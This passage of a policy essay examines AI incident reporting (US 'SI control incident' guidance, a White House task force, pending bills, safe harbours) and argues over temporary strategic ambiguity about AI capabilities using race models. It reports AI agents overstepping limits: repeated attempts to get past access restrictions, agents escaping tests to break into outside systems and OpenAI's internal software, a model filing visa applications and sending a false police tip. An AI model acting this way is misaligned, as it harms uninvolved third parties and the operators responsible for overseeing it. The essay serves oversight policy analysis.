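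AI agents would probably produce many near misses. A model may try thousands of times during testing to get past an access restriction and give up, and an investigator might want to know about these attempts. UK AISI's 19 unauthorised actions came from only a few connected behaviours, so the number of reports would depend heavily on how an agency told companies to count incidents. An agency could ask for one report per behaviour, and only when an agent had gained access or control that its operator had not allowed. That would include the events of 5 July and leave out most failed attempts.

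The burden is also limited because the frontier AI laws cover a small group of firms with their own security teams. Kraprayoon and colleagues' upper estimate of 1,000 reports a year also suggests a limited burden, though they made it before companies were running so many agents.

A harder problem is that companies have an incentive not to search old test runs. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already encourages some companies to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. Without GovAI's rule on preserving data, a wider duty to report near misses could make this problem worse, because the easiest way to avoid reporting would be to delete the records.

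Independent investigations would cost much more than reports, because the full version that METR wants takes expert staff and a great deal of computing power. GovAI therefore has good reason to limit the requirement to serious events. But somebody has to decide which events are serious before the developer changes the models or the records disappear. If that decision has to wait for evidence of deaths or a billion dollars in damage, no investigation will start until after a catastrophe.

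## The US federal channel for AI incident reports

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, issued detailed voluntary guidance for AI developers. Under its definition, an event can count as an AI incident even if it causes no deaths or damage. That same month, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents immediately and assigned a Pentagon official to design a way to do so. The task force has apparently not yet announced a reporting procedure.

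### Incidents that start with the agent

The guidance consists of ten "key practices" for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. Its main term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. According to National Law Review, such an incident must involve significant, uninstructed actions by the agent that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. These can be implicit, so an action can count even if no written rule forbade it. The guidance also covers control near misses, which need only create a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

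An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal software on 5 July would therefore qualify. The agencies' examples also include events other than hacking, such as an agent moving physical machinery or making a payment without authorisation. Hoefer thinks the definition covers an Anthropic test model's filing of 20 visa applications on a live State Department website, although the model didn't break into any system.

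"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to act. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page, which is called prompt injection, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. They reason that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The fixes also differ, since an agent that obeys an attacker needs better protection against manipulation, while an agent that oversteps on its own may have learned something in training that its developer has to correct. Mixing the two in reports would make either pattern harder to see.

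The exclusion has drawbacks. A victim suffers the same harm whoever gave the order. The developer may also not know at first whether someone tampered with the agent, and could delay reporting until it had ruled that out. It would be better to report doubtful cases immediately and correct the label later.

The tester's original finding in the water-company case still falls outside the definition, because the model was following instructions. The developer could tell CAISSI about the result anyway, but the guidance on control incidents would give developers no particular reason to do so.

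### Affected parties, then government, then the public

Seven of the practices cover preparation, detection, response and recovery. Under these practices, developers should limit what agents can reach, monitor them in ways the agents cannot interfere with, and keep the evidence after an incident. They should restart their agents only after checking that the repaired controls work. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run or test begins or resumes.

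The other three practices cover reporting, starting with reports to the affected parties. Suppose the tester's model had left the simulation, broken into a server at the software vendor and moved from there to a real water company. Under the guidance, the developer should notify both companies, since the vendor is an affected third party even though it was not the final target. The developer should also give their security teams a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did, and share the lessons with others involved, such as the firm that ran the test.

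The government comes next, with mandatory reports before voluntary ones. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, federal law already requires defence contractors with security clearances to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Under a 2022 law, CISA is finishing rules that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report significant incidents within 72 hours. In the example, the water company might have to report to CISA once those rules take effect, but the developer whose model broke in might have no federal duty to report.

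Under the guidance, developers should make any mandatory reports first, then share information on control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. This is the right focus because a list of compromised computers would not help other developers judge whether their own models might do the same.

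The last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". That phrase is vague enough to let a company delay if it wants to.

The document is voluntary, but National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company developed or used AI reasonably, and its definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A developer that ignored the practices might then have to explain in court why it did less than the government had advised. More guidance on reporting may follow, but MeriTalk found no deadlines in NIST's road map.

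### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Force on 4 October. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names its four leaders, all of whom already had other jobs:

- Jay Clayton, the chair, is the director of national intelligence.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
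- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.
- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

They report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Force made its first demand within days, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. It said that reporting incidents and repairing the harm was a national security duty for companies, not a voluntary step (UA.News, *US requires AI companies to report incidents*). Its leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

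On 15 October the Force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. At the meeting, Michael was assigned to build a reporting system that would warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. His system would cover more than the key practices, since a jailbreak is caused by a person trying to make the model misbehave. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, but it did not discuss new laws or rules.

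Two days later Clayton said that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) describes a later meeting at which the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee that oversees those teams to meet by 31 January. These promises carry out the voluntary accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September. Little about reporting seems to have been settled by early December, when the government had apparently announced no form, deadline or address for the reports Michael is supposed to receive.

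Until it does, a developer with a serious incident has to guess which office is in charge. It could send nearly the same report to CAISI, CISA, the NSA, Michael's office and the police, and still have to file with a state. A single point of entry that passed each report to the others would save time in the first days, when the developer's staff are also trying to stop the agent.

### Bills that would make reporting mandatory

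Several bills introduced in 2026 would write a federal reporting duty into law. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican representative from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to use the Pentagon's spending power (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is broader, combining incident reports with published risk plans and independent reviews (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

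| Bill | Who would report | What they would report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models the Commerce Department designates | Dangerous capabilities, attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights | Seven days | Commerce secretary, who must tell congressional leaders of the worst cases within 48 hours |
| S. 5601 | Large AI contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts | Anything that presents an acute national security risk | 72 hours | Defense secretary, who must tell the armed services committees within seven days |
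| FRONTIER Act | Companies that train frontier models | Safety incidents | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Moran's bill would be the most useful for reporting a capability finding. It expressly covers capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, like the one the tester found. If the seven-day deadline ran from day 4, when the developer confirmed the result, the Commerce Department would have a report by day 11, even though the model had not harmed or disobeyed anyone. The department would decide which models the bill covers, so a dangerous model could still be left out.

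S. 5601 might cover the same finding if the result counted as an acute national security risk and the developer either sold enough to the Pentagon or supplied a model to a company that did. Its sponsors are mainly worried about spies and model theft.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of Lori Trahan, the Democratic representative who co-wrote it. If the federal duty turned out weaker than New York's, the public would be worse off. Trahan is now working on a version that would override only less stringent state laws and expand incident reporting, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

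Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control them from January. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, which Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI. The new majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes. Clayton's interest in mandatory reporting suggests that the administration might accept a narrow law, but he has not endorsed any of these bills.

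A legal duty to report incidents would not guarantee reports either. GovAI notes that several jurisdictions already required reports, yet the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, victims, government evaluators and independent researchers.

### Pressure without a law

No statute backs the Force's demand, so a company that ignored it would not obviously be breaking any law. UA.News reports that the statement did not explain how anyone would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that did not comply.

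But the government can make trouble for such a company in other ways. The export-control order against Anthropic in June showed developers that a product can be taken off the market overnight after news of a jailbreak. That may make companies more careful, but it also gives them a reason to say less about the events Michael wants to hear about. A published law with fixed penalties would frighten them less, because they could work out the consequences of reporting in advance.

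The Force's leaders also have their own interests in the reports they would receive. Michael's department buys AI on a large scale. The Vanguard USA reports that the department is still in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, and that the department left Anthropic out of agreements with eight other companies in May. Under the planned system, Anthropic would have to describe its worst failures to a senior official of that department. Ferguson's agency can investigate a company, and the intelligence agencies that Clayton coordinates may want a dangerous capability for themselves. Nobody has shown that any of them has misused a report, but companies' lawyers will plan for the possibility.

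### What victims get

The key practices tell developers to notify victims but offer victims little guidance. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents of unauthorised actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The key practices are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, which none of those outside parties was doing at the time.

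Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, according to the article, so a victim notified after that may have no records to check the developer's account against. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI's notice to Australia and Google's confirmation of the Gemini break-ins took even longer. The author's company sells security services to potential victims, so he has an interest in the problem, but the dates support his argument.

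He recommends that companies write notification terms into their contracts with AI vendors. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted stronger contract terms. Such terms would help a vendor's customers, but they would not have helped Services Australia or the Philadelphia police, who had not hired the agents that reached them. Only a law could give such outsiders a right to prompt notice. His advice that victims report the intrusion themselves is more widely useful, because it gives the government an account besides the developer's.

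### A useful report is also evidence

A company following the key practices would report the information it has most reason to hide. Hoefer points out that a good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need this information to avoid repeating the failure, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use it to prove what the company knew and when.

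OpenAI's report shows how this could work. It disclosed that two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, staff had advised that a test of hacking ability did not need to stop. Another developer could learn from this to give on-call staff clearer rules about when to stop a test, but a lawyer suing OpenAI could cite it as a sign that the company had a warning and carried on. If OpenAI had written only that its agents had escaped and that it had since fixed the problem, the lawyer would have had less evidence, but other companies would have learned almost nothing.

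Officials have not eased this fear. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, but in the same interview he called the government "the cop on the beat" and said a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. Kupor said the Force would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in November, though Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* describes its targets as foreign actors and fraudsters rather than developers.

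A company that expects no consequences may take less care, which is a good reason to hold developers responsible. But the same officials who ask developers to report their own incidents are also threatening to use those reports against them.

### Safe harbour, privilege and separation

A safe harbour deals with the fear most directly. It can protect the company by reducing or removing penalties for incidents the company reports promptly, or it can protect only the report by keeping it out of court. Pilots get some of both when they send reports to NASA. Protecting the company is riskier with AI because the harm may fall on strangers, who would lose their chance of compensation because the developer reported the incident. Protecting only the report leaves victims free to sue with other evidence, such as their own logs or the developer's ordinary records.

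Congress has written a rule of the second kind. Under the 2022 law behind CISA's new rules, courts cannot admit a company's report to CISA as evidence, and plaintiffs cannot demand a copy. The protection also covers drafts and other documents the company created solely for the report, but not its emails or system logs. A similar rule for control incidents would let a developer explain a failure frankly without hiding the failure itself. The Force could not create this protection alone, because an official's promise does not bind private plaintiffs or state courts.

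Moran's bill encourages good-faith reporting in a different sense, by letting companies file an early notice and add details later, which would reduce delays like the one in Australia. But the bill also lets the Commerce Department share reports with law enforcement, so it would need clear limits on how prosecutors could use them.

Companies can use legal privilege without waiting for Congress. If lawyers direct an internal investigation, the company can usually keep the resulting communications and analysis out of court. The key practices don't mention privilege, but National Law Review advises companies to run investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is sensible for the company but doesn't help the government much. Most American courts hold that a company gives up privilege over a document by handing it to the government, so the company's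 safest course is to leave the full analysis with its lawyers and send officials a thin summary. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so it may fail to protect the company from a determined plaintiff while still keeping the explanation from other developers. Congress could solve part of this by providing that a report to CAISSI does not waive privilege, as the 2022 law does for reports to CISA.

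Aviation's remedy was to separate the office that receives reports from those that punish companies. In the federal channel for AI, CAISSI still comes closest to NASA's role of receiving reports, despite its reported links to the White House. Michael's system, as described so far, would instead give the reports to a group that includes the head of an enforcement agency.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers report incidents to a government agency, which would then help amend their security and safety procedures. One advantage is that officials who understood a failure could insist on a repair, whereas NASA can only pass on a warning. But developers would know that each extra detail they reported might lead to another order to change their practices. The agency could keep most of the benefit by leaving such orders to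 a separate office, which would base them on facts it had established itself.

Separation does not stop a plaintiff in a private lawsuit from demanding the report from the company, so it works best with a rule that keeps the report out of court. Congress could require companies to send CAISSI and the victims a short notice within 72 hours, giving the date, the systems affected and what the agent did. A company that failed to send the notice would lose the rule's protection. A longer explanation, covered by the rule, could follow, and CAISSI could share its lessons with other developers but not with prosecutors. Victims would have the facts they need to protect themselves and to sue, and the company would have less reason to leave the cause out of its report.

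## The case for temporary strategic ambiguity

A reporting law settles what a developer must tell officials and victims, but not how much rivals, criminals and the public should know about what the leading models can do. One possible policy is to deliberately leave all three unsure for a while.

Hardly anyone has argued in print for temporary strategic ambiguity about AI capabilities and incidents. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) uses "strategic ambiguity" to describe states that delay choosing between competing AI suppliers to keep access to several. Eric Drexler comes closer in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. He argues that governments can use uncertainty about AI to promote stability, because none of them can be confident of winning a race. But most of the uncertainty he describes is unavoidable, and he wants governments to verify some facts to one another rather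 than create more uncertainty.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the most developed argument, using a mathematical model which suggests that competitors may take fewer risks when they know less about each other. Three other arguments, about defenders, rivals and thieves, are reconstructed from the work of writers who mostly wanted early private warnings or better security.

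### Silence, vagueness and false statements

The developer in the water-company case could keep outsiders unsure by saying nothing about the test, by admitting that it runs such tests but giving no figures, or by telling reporters that the model had failed.

Silence conceals a result only if nobody expects the company to publish one. If a company published hacking scores for its last five models and leaves them out for the sixth, its rivals can infer a good deal from the omission. The company can avoid this by giving the same standard answer whatever the result. Staff need the approved wording in advance, because a spokesperson who improvises may reveal more by hesitating than by answering.

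A false statement is much harder to defend. Water companies might rely on it and postpone repairs, investors might sue, and people would doubt the developer's next denial. Lies about strength can also provoke the race they are meant to prevent. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

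The arguments below therefore apply only to silence and vagueness.

### What defenders gain, and what rivals and thieves miss

As *Coordinated Disclosure* points out, defenders gain time while attackers don't yet know that a capability exists.

Strategic ambiguity also leaves defenders unprepared if they haven't been told. A security researcher quoted in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) uses frontier models to see how attacks are developing, and worries that restricting the models would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly argues that allies need the same capabilities that justify the restrictions, and recommends giving priority access to allied cyber agencies, operators of essential services and the teams that respond to attacks. Ambiguity helps defence only if it is combined with private disclosure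 of this kind, but every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

A vague public warning helps defenders more than silence does. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, publicly called for a "whole-of-society response" to growing cyber risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). No government can organise such a response in secret. But a water company can act on a general warning without knowing that a particular model succeeded in six runs out of twenty.

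Ambiguity might also keep rivals from learning what is achievable. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even showing that something can be done may intensify competition. President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States had a satellite in orbit within four months of the launch.

There is only weak evidence that rivals need an announcement to prompt them to develop AI hacking capabilities. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a comparable jump in UK AISI's tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement, so it must already have been developing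 similar capabilities.

According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have stayed close partly through loopholes in export controls and partly through distillation, the training of a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this. But if it is right, hiding test scores would do little, because distilling a model requires access to it but not to its scores.

Hiding that something is possible matters more when nobody expects it. Four OpenAI staff give an example in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). Britain's signals intelligence agency worked out public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, and kept it secret for years before others published it. They call this a "technological secret", one that a clever enough person could rediscover without stealing anything. They also ask whether AI will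 shorten the life of such secrets, since a good enough model might work them out too. A surprising AI capability could therefore be worth hiding but unusually hard to hide for long.

Finally, ambiguity would make it harder for thieves to know what to steal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a state might attack a rival's AI project, first using espionage to find targets and then moving on to sabotage. If several companies give the same vague answers, a spy has to do more work to learn which one has the model worth stealing.

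Strategic ambiguity would hinder a criminal gang more than a capable intelligence service, which could steal what a company doesn't publish. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes a RAND scale of five security levels, from one that would deter hobbyists to one that could withstand the world's best attackers. Google has said its security for Gemini 2.5 matched the second level. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed their models.

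A government may also not realize that its secret has been stolen. According to FAS's *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US*, officials writing the internal history of the Manhattan Project in 1944 still thought they had kept spies from getting any substantial information about the atomic bomb. Soviet spying probably saved Moscow a year or two in building its own. A government that makes the same mistake about AI could withhold information from its own water companies that a hostile state already has.

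### A race between two teams

The safety argument for ambiguity is that companies or countries will cut fewer corners if they don't know how close their competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety is 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

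A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), with every value equally likely. A high μ means skill counts for more than cutting corners. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

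Suppose first that two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, and that nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. Both teams choose the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount. Because the cut gains it nothing, both teams stay fully safe and the risk of disaster is zero.

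If each team knows its own skill but not its rival's, then in equilibrium it sets its safety at half its skill. A team with a skill of 1.5 chooses 0.75, and one with 0.4 chooses only 0.2. Weak teams take more risk because they would rarely win otherwise. The more skilled team still always wins. Its skill averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the overall risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both teams know both skill levels, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between them. With skills of 1.5 and 1.2, if the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, its rival could overtake it by giving up nearly all of its own safety. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With skills of 1.5 and 0.3, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Under private knowledge, the leader would have run a 25% risk in both races. Averaged over every possible pair of teams, the risk with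 public knowledge is 5/12, or about 42%.

The result changes if the rivals are less hostile and corner-cutting matters more than skill. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 50% |
| Their own skill only | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% | 67% |

Total ignorance is safest in both columns, and Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now routinely test their own models, so strategic ambiguity could at best keep them in the middle row, which should therefore be compared with the bottom one. Secrecy about rivals lowers the risk by about eight percentage points in one case and raises it by about eleven in the other. The model therefore does not support secrecy in general,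 though its percentages are not forecasts.

### When publishing lowers the risk

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. A team whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.3, a team wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% if *m* is 10.

They found that telling rivals about each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less hard, while those that learn they are close abandon safety to get ahead. The second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In their main simulation, with enmity set to 0.9, publication became the riskier choice once decisiveness, *m*, passed about 6, where a lead of 0.3 wins 86% of the time. Below that, cutting corners on safety adds too little to the chance of winning, and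 a leader that knows its rival is close has less reason to do it. Under secrecy, teams that believe they are weak keep cutting corners.

The strength of the argument for ambiguity therefore depends on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a field matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and it put speed ahead of caution.

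AI companies can now predict roughly how much a model will improve with more computing power, which suggests a decisive race. Drexler's examples suggest the opposite, since new methods have repeatedly reduced the computing power that experts thought necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept selling their models after matching each other, so coming second by a few weeks did neither much harm. The United States and China, however, may each see second place as a lasting danger, so the safety argument for ambiguity is more plausible between those governments than between American companies.

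Neither paper measured what real developers do. Some evidence comes from *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND. In it, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out that companies once held finished models back for many months but later gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks to test them. He accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did.

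Under a policy like that, a company that can't see what its rivals are doing may persuade itself that they have already cut corners. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping a model's hacking scores private for a time while publishing how long they tested it and which safeguards they use.

### Hiding and showing military strength

States have faced the same choice with weapons. In research that Emery-Xu and colleagues review, Andrew Kydd found that states seen as weak tend to arm in secret to get better terms later. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori found that states may prefer to hide their strength even when doing so makes war more likely. Secrecy can therefore make sense for one government while leaving everybody else worse off.

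South Africa is the best historical case for concealment. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990. Other countries suspected a programme but didn't know how far it had got, and no regional arms race followed. This is only limited evidence that concealment prevented one, because South Africa's neighbours had little prospect of building a bomb even if they had known. The missile race after Khrushchev's boast shows that ambiguity can lead to an arms race when a powerful rival has to guess at a country's capabilities.

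Openness has sometimes calmed competition too. Most nuclear powers let the size of their arsenals become known, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this helps persuade weaker states that racing would be pointless. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, suggests that a visible gap is reassuring only when the rivals are not too hostile. In that case the laggard generally avoids a risky technology unless it catches up, whereas a wider gap between bitter enemies increases the danger.

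Pruet and colleagues explain how a gap could lead to war. If AI improves gradually, a state that is behind has time to respond and little reason to attack. If it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage suddenly, attacking first becomes more attractive. Hiding a large lead might prevent that fear, but secrecy might also cause it if the rival imagines a lead that doesn't exist.

A company can contribute to this without meaning to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Chinese officials could interpret an American developer's silence about a new model the same way, even if the US government knew no more about the model than they did.

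### Kreps's objection

In the RAND collection, political scientist Sarah Kreps argues against long periods of ambiguity about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. She argues that the greatest danger comes from the uncertain years before AGI rather than from its arrival. In those years, governments don't know what their rivals have, what they intend or what would provoke them.

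Kreps bases this on the security dilemma, an idea associated with the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one state strengthens its defences, another can't tell whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms in response. AI makes this worse because nobody can count models from a satellite the way they count missile silos. Kreps compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while knowing little about each other. She wants developers to publish test results, general descriptions of their models and the computing power they use, but keep designs and training data secret.

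Her argument is strong against ambiguity that lasts for years and weaker against a delay of three months. But short delays can add up. If a developer releases a major model every four months and keeps each one's abilities vague for three, outsiders spend nine months of every year unsure what its latest model can do. An expiry date for each finding does not prevent this unless the developer also publishes enough about older models for others to follow the trend.

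Parts of Kreps's case are speculative. She hopes that AGI, which she expects in 15 to 30 years, will help governments foresee how a crisis might escalate. Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger and predicted that AI would do almost all computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Kreps also concedes that a state may end up at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress and its rival doesn't.

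Karl Mueller's essay in the collection describes a trade-off between concealment and transparency. A government can discourage an attack on its AI projects by concealing and protecting them, so that an attack looks unlikely to work, or it can reassure its rival by being transparent, so that an attack looks unnecessary. Drexler suggests verifying agreed limits on a system without revealing how it works, which could provide some concealment and some reassurance. *The IAEA Solution* describes a different bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Both ideas require the two sides to know roughly where they stand relative to each other, so prolonged ambiguity would make them harder to negotiate.

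The United States and China have begun more modestly. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks, the next due by November. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network without instructions, Washington could use the channel to explain this before Beijing treated the break-in as a deliberate attack.

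This answers part of Kreps's objection, because governments can be candid about incidents while staying vague about what their best models can do. They can't fully separate the two, since an honest account of a break-in shows what the agents were able to do. The channel is also less useful against fear of a hidden lead, because China and the United States would have little reason to believe each other's denials without some way to check them.

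### How long ambiguity could last

Ambiguity about a capability stops protecting anyone once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

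The institute ran two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The longer test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The second comparison is less reliable because it rests on fewer simulations.

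The real lag could be a little shorter, since the institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. It could also be longer for the newest capabilities. The institute warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A later British and American test, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open model at hacking but still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks.

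Attacks also get cheaper as other models catch up. A full run of the network attack cost roughly $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

A developer may gain extra time before release. If internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, as the America First Policy Institute estimates, the period from discovery to an open equivalent would be roughly six to nine months. But one company can't keep the state of the whole field unclear by itself, because a closed competitor can end the ambiguity much sooner by announcing a similar result, as happened with GPT-5.5.

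There seems to be no good estimate of how long defenders need, but some earlier figures give a rough idea. If a vendor takes 52 days to write a patch, the average for Project Zero's reports in 2021, and customers take two months to install it, the whole process takes a little under four months, which just fits within the shortest lag. Many customers take longer to install patches, as WannaCry showed, and volunteer projects take longer to write them.

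For hacking, about three months of ambiguity looks defensible and six months looks like the limit. Keeping quiet longer would not protect the slowest defenders, because attackers would probably have a comparable open model before those defenders finished their repairs.

These figures don't apply to biological weapons. UK AISI says its estimate covers only hacking. Developing vaccines or improving the screening of DNA orders can take much longer than patching software. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to eight months for AI in general, based on outside data. Secrecy about a biological capability might therefore end well before the defences were ready.

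### What would make it temporary

Secrecy rarely ends on its own, because the people who keep a secret seldom suffer from keeping it. Setting four rules before anyone has something to hide would make secrecy more likely to end.

Ambiguity should start only on a stated trigger, which would require a confirmed finding above a published threshold and a named group of defenders with a specific job to do, such as patching the software that the model broke into. Waiting would achieve little if no defender could use the time. Fear of embarrassment or a fall in the share price would not qualify. De Mooy's proposal to publish thresholds and keep test methods secret would fit this rule.

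The period of ambiguity should have an expiry date from the start. For a hacking capability, it could last 90 days, with one extension to 180 at most. It should end early if an open model reaches the same level, if the finding leaks, or if an attacker uses the capability. Anyone who wanted more time would have to show what the defenders had done so far and what they would do with the rest. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* similarly makes public disclosure the normal rule for much critical information and has a government body handle what is too sensitive to publish.

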